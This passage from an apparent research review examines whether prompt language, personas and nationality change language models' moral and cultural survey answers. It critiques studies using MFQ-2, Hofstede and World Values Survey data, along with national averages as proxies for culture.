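Verdicts flipped in 19% of comparisons between English and Chinese reasoning about the same text, but in only 3% of the comparisons where the reasoning was most similar. This could be because different arguments lead the model to different verdicts. The model could also be settling on a verdict first and then writing a justification, which would produce the same pattern because justifications for opposite verdicts are bound to differ.

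Testing only two languages also leaves it unclear whether Chinese in particular makes verdicts milder or whether any language other than English would. Li and colleagues compare the result to the foreign-language effect in people. The comparison fits Ernie poorly, because Ernie, which showed the largest reasoning effect, is a Chinese-made model and Chinese is hardly a foreign language to it.

### A language effect without written reasoning

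Prompt language can affect a model's answers even when the model writes no reasoning. JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns a probability for each answer option and never generates text. *Calibrated to Whom?* tested it that month and had it answer Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched on age and gender.

The study measured how far JEV's answers moved when the persona changed from American to Saudi. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the resulting difference on Hofstede's six dimensions and $\mathbf{h}$ the difference between the two countries' published scores. The share of the reference difference that JEV covered is

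$$s = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2}.$$

A share of 100% means that the answers moved as far in the reference direction as the published scores do. The share was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic.

A model can have a high share and still get part of the profile wrong, because the formula ignores movement in other directions. In English, for example, JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones on long-term orientation, whereas Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points above the American one. The Arabic answers showed a smaller national difference than the English ones but were no less accurate overall, because the distance between $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ was about 60% of the length of $\mathbf{h}$ in both languages.

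In another request format, the researchers varied the language of the persona description separately from that of the questions:

| Share of the reference difference | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Persona description in English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Persona description in Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Asking the questions in Arabic lowered the share by 29.5 points on average, while describing the persona in Arabic lowered it by 3.9 points. On some questions, the difference between nationalities disappeared. In English, JEV's Saudi personas agreed more than its American ones that nobody should break an organization's rules, but in Arabic the two groups gave almost the same answer.

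The translation could explain this, because the Arabic sentence about rules may be easier or harder for everyone to endorse than the English one. JEV may also understand Arabic less well, since TypeSafe trained it mainly on English. In the main request format, it was less confident in Arabic. But when the two languages were mixed, confidence tended to follow the language of the persona description, while the size of the national difference followed the language of the questions. This suggests that poor understanding of Arabic isn't the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the confidence gap was clear in only three of the eight request formats. A second Arabic translation would be a better test, but the study used only the official one.

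The results don't fit well with the explanation that JEV absorbed Saudi norms. In both languages, the answers JEV gave without a persona were closer to those it gave with American personas than to those it gave with Saudi ones. Switching to Arabic moved these answers in the Saudi direction on only one of six dimensions in the main request format, and on three or four in the other formats.

These questions are mostly about work and everyday life, and the study tested how JEV portrays two nationalities, so its figures can't be compared directly with the verdicts on Reddit stories. But a model that writes nothing still showed a language effect, so the language of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

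### Do answers move toward those of the language's speakers?

If models absorb moral norms from text, prompting them in Chinese should bring their answers closer to those of Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2. The models answered the MFQ-2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce can be justified. They answered in both English and Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none, and repeated each condition 20 times.

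Haslett and colleagues standardized each respondent's answers to remove any general habit of giving high or low ratings. They then scored how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each human participant's, with 1 meaning an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one. All 20 models were more similar to American than to Chinese participants on both surveys, by an average of 0.175 on the MFQ-2 and 0.30 on the World Values Survey.

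Matching a participant's language raised the similarity by 0.017 on the MFQ-2 and 0.042 on the World Values Survey. Matching the nationality with a persona raised it by 0.014 and 0.038. These effects are small, but switching from English to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese participants and also takes it further from American ones. The gap between the two therefore narrows by about twice the published figure:

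| | Gap in favor of Americans | Narrowing from a switch to Chinese | Narrowing from a switch to a Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-2 | 0.175 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| World Values Survey | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.076 |

Switching to Chinese appears to close about a fifth of the gap on the MFQ-2 and somewhat more than a quarter on the World Values Survey, though the comparison is rough because the gaps come from an analysis without personas. The answers are still clearly closer to Americans' answers.

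Even this movement could come from the translation rather than from absorbed norms. The Chinese participants also read the questions in Chinese. If the Chinese version of an item is easier to agree with, people and models will both rate it higher, and their answers will become more similar even if their values don't. To rule this out, researchers could compare the models with bilingual Chinese participants who answered in English.

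The human benchmark for the MFQ-2 is also open to doubt. Atari and colleagues tested the questionnaire's invariance in 19 nations, but China wasn't one of them, and the average Chinese answers resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese participants. But the models leaned toward American answers much more strongly, mostly because of the care items, which Americans and models rated highly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have raised the models' ratings of these items. They also mention that much of the internet is in English and that Chinese companies may have trained on American models' output. They present these explanations as speculation because the companies don't publish their training data.

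The verdicts in Li and colleagues' study don't show models moving toward Chinese opinion either. All 13 models tested on the Chinese stories condemned fewer narrators than are marked as wrong in the dataset's Chinese labels, and most condemned even fewer when everything was in Chinese. But those labels come from multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues rewrote as stories, so nobody knows how Chinese readers would judge the stories themselves.

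### Lower scores on everything

A model may also answer a whole questionnaire differently in another language. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four small or older models, 100 times in each of eight languages. Language had a significant effect on every moral foundation. Aksoy concludes that models adapt to a language's culture instead of imposing English norms. But answers that differ from the English ones show adaptation only if they also move toward those of the language's speakers.

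Models' purity scores seem to vary with prompt language in the opposite direction from human scores. All of Aksoy's four models scored higher on purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese, whereas Asian participants in the original MFQ study scored higher than Western ones. Haslett and colleagues treat this result as a sign that prompt language changes answers without aligning them with speakers' values.

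That conclusion depends on using raw scores. Three of the models gave lower ratings overall in the second group of languages, which suggests an answering habit or a difference in the translated answer options. The table shows the first group's average minus the second group's, calculated from Aksoy's results.

| Model | All six foundations | Purity | Purity minus the average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
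| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.44 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.19 | −0.26 |

After this correction, which is like the one Schwartz recommends for people, purity ranks relatively higher in the second group for three of the four models, which fits the absorbed-norms explanation. But loyalty and authority rank relatively lower for Llama in those languages, which doesn't fit. Aksoy's data therefore neither refute this explanation nor support it much, but they are a good reason not to interpret raw scores in different languages as values.

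### Weaker command or different morals?

Weaker command would explain why some languages do worse than others. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. Their revised text includes models from 2026, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One of their datasets was UniMoral, whose dilemmas and human judgments come from speakers of each language, so no translation could have changed the question. Agreement with the human majority, measured by F1, was as follows:

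| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues infer that translation isn't the main reason for the differences between languages. UniMoral supports this inference but doesn't prove it, because each language has its own 194 dilemmas and some sets may contain harder cases than others.

Different morals alone cannot explain such a low Hindi score. Each dilemma offers two actions. If people preferred each action equally often, a model that always chose the first would have an F1 of 0.33, and one that chose randomly would score about 0.5. Some models probably misunderstood the Hindi instructions, kept choosing the same option or failed to answer in the required format. In one example from another dataset, a model's Hindi answer contained no usable verdict.

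Larger versions of Qwen3.5 improved most in Arabic and Hindi, as expected if weak command of the language was the problem. But the largest Gemma 4 did worse in those languages than some smaller versions, so size isn't a reliable substitute for better training in a language.

On the Chinese-origin dataset, Russian had the highest score, at only 0.51. Each item pairs a situation with either the right or the wrong action, so guessing would score about the same. The finding that English does as well as Chinese on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about whose norms the models follow.

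Farid and colleagues also looked for absorbed norms more directly by testing whether the moral profiles of UniMoral's human annotators predicted the models' choices. The care foundation did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. When Llama 3.3 70B classified the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B wrote, utilitarian arguments dominated in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty dominated. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence of shared moral reasoning. But in some prompts they told the model which ethical theory to use, including utilitarianism, so part of the similarity comes from the instructions.

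Only one model, OLMo-2-32B, had training data that could be examined. When short passages in its answers matched the training text, the sources were mostly in the language of the answer and often from regions where that language is spoken. However, only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched, and a match doesn't show that the source caused the verdict. The model was trained on local text, but it remains unclear whether it learned local norms from that text.

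Weaker command of Chinese is still not a good explanation for why strong models' judgments shift when the prompt is in Chinese. Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, had the largest reasoning effect in Li and colleagues' study. If poor command of a language contributed to that effect, the language may have been English.

### Institutions, safety training and a missed main test

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one way a model might absorb norms. Where officials demand bribes and courts don't work, people may come to see paying a bribe as acceptable, and a model might learn this from what they write. The study had six models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, rate how acceptable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages ranging from Danish to Bengali.

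The first study, with 48,128 ratings, used stories that described the institutions openly, such as one about an informal payment to a government official. Ratings didn't differ significantly more between languages for these stories than for personal dilemmas (p = .594), and they didn't differ significantly more between languages from countries with less similar institutions (p = .101).

Powdthavee suspected that words such as "government official" trigger safety training and so make answers similar in every language. The second study therefore added 15 ambiguous stories, in which the institution matters but nobody says that it has failed, and compared them with 15 explicit versions and nine personal dilemmas. It measured divergence on each story as the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings.

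| Test | Status | p |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous stories diverge more than explicit ones | Preregistered main contrast | .086 |
| Ambiguous stories diverge more than personal dilemmas | Secondary | .007 |
| Explicit stories diverge more than personal dilemmas | Secondary | .142 |
| Ratings of ambiguous stories track institutional differences, nine languages | Preregistered | .206 |
| The same, without Chinese | Exploratory, after seeing the data | .033 |

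Powdthavee's abstract reports the larger divergence relative to personal dilemmas and a link with institutions "with one theoretically informative exception". It does not mention that the main contrast was not statistically significant, or that the link was significant only when Chinese, the exception, was excluded. The article acknowledges both and calls for a replication.

The missed contrast matters because the suppression theory claims that explicit wording reduces differences between languages, and only a comparison of ambiguous with explicit stories tests this. If one kind of story differs significantly from personal dilemmas and the other doesn't, that doesn't show that the two kinds differ from each other.

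One test in the full sample did favor the theory, since the link between ratings and institutions was stronger for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones (p = .036). But we get the published test statistic by treating the 36 pairs of languages as independent observations. Each language appears in eight of those pairs, so the p-value is probably too low. The correlation with institutional differences also changed from 0.38 in the first study to −0.28 for explicit stories in the second, which suggests that nine languages are too few to estimate it well.

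Even the significant secondary result may be an artifact of the translations and the rating scale. The explicit stories and personal dilemmas had two renderings in each language, one natural and one direct, while the ambiguous stories had only the direct one. Averaging two renderings cancels some of the translation errors, which would reduce the divergence between languages for the explicit stories and personal dilemmas. The personal dilemmas were also rated closer to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for languages to differ.

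The best evidence for uneven safety training in this study comes from DeepSeek. In Chinese, it rated the institutional stories as less acceptable than the four Western models did. The difference was much smaller in English and absent for personal dilemmas in Chinese. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek's developer had trained it to be careful about corruption and government in Chinese. However, the effect was modest and the analysis was exploratory. The analysis also treated repeated ratings of the same stories as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

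None of these studies compared the same model before and after safety training. Researchers could do this with an open-weight model whose developer has released both. If reasoning in Chinese made verdicts milder in both versions, safety training wouldn't be the cause.

### Which explanations survive

For models that write out their reasoning, the language they reason in is the best-supported cause of one-directional shifts, though the evidence so far covers only English and Chinese. A change in the question itself remains a good explanation for individual verdicts that flip and for JEV's weaker national differences in Arabic. Weaker command of the language is a plausible cause for small models in Hindi and Arabic. Safety training may well matter too, but the evidence is indirect.

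The idea that a model takes on the values of a language's speakers fits the evidence worst. Asking 20 models in Chinese moved their answers slightly toward those of Chinese participants, and shared wording could account for some of that shift. A weaker version is still possible, in which models absorb some local norms but later training mostly overrides them.

A better experiment would give the same stories to models and to speakers of each language, and would include a reworded version of each story within each language. If rewording English stories flips 15% of verdicts and translating them into Chinese flips 18%, most of the flips after translation have little to do with Chinese. The human verdicts would then show whether the remaining shift brings the model's verdicts closer to those of Chinese speakers.

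## Can nation or language stand in for culture?

Researchers usually test whether a model's answers fit a culture by comparing them with a country's survey average. For Mexico, they might ask the model the survey questions in Spanish, tell it that it is Mexican, or do both. If its answers are close to the Mexican average, they count the model as close to Mexican culture.

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They used 94 World Values Survey questions for 21 country-language pairs, asking each question in the local language and telling the model to respond as a citizen of the country would. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human average by at least half of that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 therefore counts as wrong where people average 2, but an answer of 5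 counts as right where people average 8. Reversing the scale would make the first answer right and the second wrong.

A better scoring rule would fix that, but it would still assume that people in a country have similar values, that a language belongs to one culture, and that an average answer reflects a view someone holds. The last assumption fails most visibly in a divided country. If half the population answers 1 on whether abortion can be justified and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 gets a nearly perfect score, even though nobody there holds that opinion.

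Kazemi and colleagues favored languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Indonesian, Hausa and Shona, because text in Spanish comes from many societies. This matches each language more closely to a country, but it also means that nobody can tell whether the language of the question or the country named in the prompt produced an answer.

### A gap of 0.4 between two countries

Suppose the average score for tradition is 3.4 in one country and 3.0 in another, and that scores within each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0. With equally large populations, the overall average is 3.2. Each country lies 0.2 away from it, so the variance between countries is 0.2² = 0.04. The share of all variance that nation explains is then

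$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 1.00} \approx 4\%.$$

If we pick one person at random from each country, the difference between their scores has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person from the country with the higher average therefore scores higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Knowing someone's country also barely helps predict their tradition score. Guessing 3.2 for everybody gives a typical error of 1.02, and guessing each person's national average lowers it by 2%, to 1.00. Knowing their answer to one other question that correlates at 0.5 with tradition would lower the error by about 13%.

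The picture changes completely once we compare averages instead of people:

| What we compare | Share of variance between the countries | How often the one from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4% | 61% |
| Regions that truly differ by a standard deviation of 0.1, with 200 respondents each | 73% | 99% |
| Random groups of 200 people | 89% | Practically always |

Each person's values are the same in both rows. Averaging over 200 people removes most of the variation among individuals but leaves the gap between nations unchanged. Much of the dispute over whether nations are meaningful units arises because one side cites the first row and the other cites the second.

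### How much variation lies within countries

It is realistic for country to account for 4% of the variance in survey answers. Hofstede put the share at 4.2% in his survey of IBM employees, and a later reanalysis of the same data found between 1% and 7%, depending on the question (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*).

Their own estimate is higher. They combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that 16% to 21% of the variance in the four original dimensions was between countries. But each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, so the figure should be compared with the lower rows of the table. The share would probably be much smaller among individuals.

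The 16% to 21% figure is strikingly low for averages, partly for reasons that have little to do with culture. The studies came from different decades and used eight families of questionnaires, which the researchers could only partly put on a common scale. The researchers also merged some countries into regions, so any difference between two Arab countries counted as variation within one region. The rest of the variation presumably comes from real differences between the groups the studies sampled.

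Occupation was the most interesting alternative to nation for grouping samples. Seven occupational categories, from workers to top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Hofstede's questions on this dimension are largely about bosses and subordinates, so people at different levels of a hierarchy could be expected to answer them differently. Occupation explained less of the variance in masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing competition over care, than country did (12.8% against 18.5%).

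Taras and colleagues also report that economic freedom, corruption and several other conditions separated the samples better than country did. This is weaker evidence against using nation to stand in for culture than it appears, because these conditions are measured for whole countries. In any one year, grouping countries into six levels of economic freedom can't explain more variance than keeping them separate. The advantage must come from changes over time, the merged regions, missing data or the way the comparison adjusts for the number of categories.

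Other questionnaires provide similar evidence. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed answers from about 169,000 people in three datasets, the largest with representative samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter. People nearly everywhere highly valued autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that is shared within cultures and differs between them.

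One objection is that people judge themselves against their neighbors. A woman in a very traditional town, for example, may call herself untraditional. If everyone answers this way, countries will look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for differences in answering habits, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

The consensus makes a model's score against a national average hard to interpret. If most countries rank values similarly, a model can be as close to the averages of thirty other countries as it is to Mexico's. A high score for Mexico is weak evidence that the model reflects specifically Mexican values until the researcher has shown that its scores for other countries are lower.

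Measurement problems can make these shares too low or too high. Random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries, so it lowers nation's share. If half of the variance within each country in the example were noise, nation's true share would be about 7%, not 4%. But value and moral questionnaires often fail invariance tests between countries, so some of the gap may come from the questions rather than from real differences. If translation produced 0.2 points of the 0.4-point gap, the true share would be 1%.

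### Regions that cluster by nation

*Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012) is the best-known defense of using nations as units. Minkov and Hofstede reasoned that if national culture were unimportant, regions from different countries would mix when sorted by their values. Their test, as van Pinxteren describes it, used World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries. In the seven sub-Saharan African countries in the sample, 58 of the 64 regions grouped with other regions of their own nation.

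Africa is a hard case for the idea of national culture, because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for who lived there. Taras and colleagues point out that Britain formed modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. African regions still group by nation, which suggests that a century of shared schools, laws and media can affect values a good deal, or that people's values were more alike across ethnic lines than the critics assume.

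But regions can cluster this way even when individuals vary enormously. In the example above, nation explained 4% of the variance among individuals, yet regions would still group by nation almost perfectly. Regions of one country also tend to share a survey organization and a fieldwork period, and often a translation. Any shared error will make their results more similar, just as a shared culture would. Comparing regions on either side of a border where people speak the same language and answer the same translation would rule out translation as an explanation.

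Plamen Akaliyski, Christian Welzel, Michael Bond and Michael Minkov argued more broadly in 2021 that culture is a property of groups, so it's a mistake to judge nations by how well they predict individuals. They compared a national culture to a gravitational field, which draws individuals and subcultures toward a center without holding them all in the same place.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that national averages are meaningless. It doesn't help a researcher who tells a model to answer as one Mexican and then compares that answer with the national average, because anyone who makes the argument has given up the claim that the average describes a person.

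A single question separates individuals poorly, but combining many questions works better, which also supports the defenders. With the gap of 0.4, a guess about which of the two countries someone comes from will be right 58% of the time based on one answer, and 81% of the time based on 20 answers if the questions all have the same gap and are otherwise unrelated. Real questions overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a whole profile of answers can still be recognizably national even if no single answer is.

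Measures of cultural distance build on this by combining many survey questions. The index on which Egypt scores 0.234 relative to the United States adapts a statistic from population genetics, the share of variation that lies between two populations. Roughly speaking, 23% of the variation in Americans' and Egyptians' answers lies between the two countries, and the rest lies within them. An index like this measures how different two nations are, rather than whether they count as different cultures. Researchers can also calculate it for religious groups, regions or social classes, so they don't have to assume that nations are the right units.

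### Three Spanish-speaking countries and three Arabic-speaking ones

The clearest way to separate the effects of language and nation is to compare several countries that share a language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues did this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of language and country. Arabic was paired with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. French was paired only with Canada, and Hindi, Russian and Chinese also had one country each.

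Each model answered under four conditions: prompted in the language alone, told that the user was from the country, told to answer as if it were from the country, or asked how somebody from the country would answer. The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the distribution of answers from the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each condition reduced this distance compared with the model's ordinary English answer. Negative numbers mean that the prompt moved the model's answers further from the people's answers.

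| Model | Language alone | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt's language shifted the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on the same scale, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the answers of that language's speakers. So a Spanish prompt is a poor substitute for naming a country. Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which it worked no better than a persona.

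The clearest evidence about language comes from the three English-speaking countries, which had the same survey questions. Naming the country helped much more for Kenya than for Great Britain or the United States. With GPT-5.4, the forecast reduced the distance by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. This is probably partly because the model's ordinary English answers were already closer to British and American answers than to Kenyan ones.

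A model made for a language isn't necessarily closer to its speakers' answers either. When asked to forecast answers in the three Arabic-speaking countries, Jais-2-8B-Chat, a small model built around Arabic, moved away from people's answers by 0.022 on average, while GPT-5.4 moved toward them by 0.114. The models' difference in size may explain much of this.

Even the best forecasts closed only about a fifth of the original distance, but part of the remaining distance comes from how the researchers measured it. They compared a single answer with a whole distribution. If 62% of Mexicans answer yes to a question, a forecast of yes is still 0.38 away from the distribution of their answers, and no other single answer is closer. A fairer test would have the model estimate the percentages.

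The gains also came mostly from a few topics. All four models improved most on religion, where it's enough to know that Jordan is devout and Great Britain isn't. They did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 underestimated how much Chinese respondents trust theirs. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. The second mistake looks like a stereotype about Latin America in general. Researchers could check for regional stereotypes by also scoring the Mexican forecasts against the Colombian and Argentine data. If the forecasts fit all three countries equally well, the model has learned little about Mexico in particular.

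### The same English prompt for Nigeria and the United States

In an audit of everyday advice, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas on matters such as arranged marriage and caring for aging parents. The prompts covered ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with or without the sentence "I am from [country]."

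This design separates language from nationality in most of the countries, but not in Nigeria, where the study used English as the local language. The local-language and English prompts that name Nigeria are therefore identical. Without the country's name, a Nigerian's prompt is also identical to an American's, so the same advice is used as evidence of how the model treats two societies.

Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with national averages from the World Values Survey. Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85) and a reversed one for Japan (−0.43). These gaps are not trustworthy, because a survey answer rescaled to run from 1 to 5 does not share a zero point with a rating of advice. The missing constant in Hofstede's scores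 creates the same problem.

The national values are also implausible. They show Germans accepting divorce slightly less than Indians do (2.35 against 2.39). The audit probably used the wrong item, because it lists question 45 for divorce, but that question in the survey's questionnaire is about greater respect for authority. China scores exactly 1.00 on deference to authority, described as the lowest possible value, so every Chinese respondent would have to have given the same extreme answer.

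These problems don't affect the comparison between languages, which doesn't depend on the survey. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Neither the Claude nor the Gemini result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three models. If both results hold up, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language carries one culture's values, because the same languages shifted the two models' advice in opposite directions.

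### Is closeness to a culture a stable property?

The usual practice also assumes that a model has some fixed degree of closeness to a culture. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tested this assumption on leading models of the time. Changes in question format that had nothing to do with culture substantially changed the results. A model's closeness to a culture on some dimensions didn't reliably predict its closeness on others, and instructions to take a particular cultural perspective had erratic effects.

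Those models are now old, but results from 2026 show the same unevenness between topics. Qwen3-235B's forecasts moved 0.187 toward people's answers on religion and science, and 0.022 away from them on trust and institutions. Qwen would look good at representing countries on a benchmark with many questions about God, and bad on one about courts and parliaments. A single score for closeness to Mexico therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

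Naitian Zhou, David Bamman and Isaac Bleaman, in *Culture Is Not Trivia* (2025), trace such problems to the lack of a theory of culture in language technology. Researchers use whatever proxy comes with the data, usually nationality, and end up with benchmarks that overlook differences within countries and stay fixed while cultures change. They suggest that much of this work should aim instead at localization, which means adapting a system to a particular community and its needs. For example, a clinic in Oaxaca that wants a chatbot for its patients needs to know how they talk about illness, and in which languages, but doesn't need to define Mexican culture.

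### When a national average is good enough

A national average is appropriate for claims about nations. A researcher can use it to check whether a model correctly predicts that Jordanians are more religious than Britons on average, or whether attitudes to divorce in a country have changed over twenty years. It can also reveal gross errors, such as a simulated survey in which most Egyptians call religion unimportant. The questions must be comparable between the countries, and the gap should be large relative to plausible translation errors.

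A national average is a bad guide to how a model should treat a person. Someone who mentions living in India has revealed very little about whether they would welcome an arranged marriage, and they will probably reveal more in their next sentence. An average can even be unrepresentative of its own country. For example, the average Chinese answers to the MFQ-2 were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

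The simplest replacement is the full distribution of answers. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke recommend it for research on Schwartz's values because averages hide how the values of people within a culture fit together or conflict. Suppose tradition and stimulation both average 3.5 in two countries. In the first, everyone may value both moderately, while in the second, half the people may value tradition highly and the other half stimulation. A model that simulates the second country should produce both kinds of people, but comparing averages would not show whether it does.

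Another option is to accept a range of answers. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people from eight countries which of five replies best suited a conversation, such as a proud or a humble reply to a question about an exam. A model's choice counted as correct if it fell within the middle half of the estimated distribution of answers for a country. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 64% correct for the United States and 49% for India.

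Those percentages are hard to interpret because the width of the range depends on how much the raters disagreed. In an example from the article, three of the five replies count as correct, so a random guess would succeed 60% of the time. If all the raters had agreed, it would succeed 20% of the time. With only three raters per country, the width also depends largely on chance. Scoring against a range makes sense, but it needs far more raters and a comparison with random guessing.

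Researchers can also group people by religion, education, age, region or occupation as well as nationality, but smaller groups give less precise estimates. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people evenly among five religious groups and three levels of education leaves about 67 people in each cell. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference between two cells then has a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.04 for the difference between two countries. Statistical models that estimate each small group partly from data on similar groups can recover some of the lost precision. Choosing the divisions by topic would also help, for example by using religion for questions about divorce and occupation for questions about bosses.
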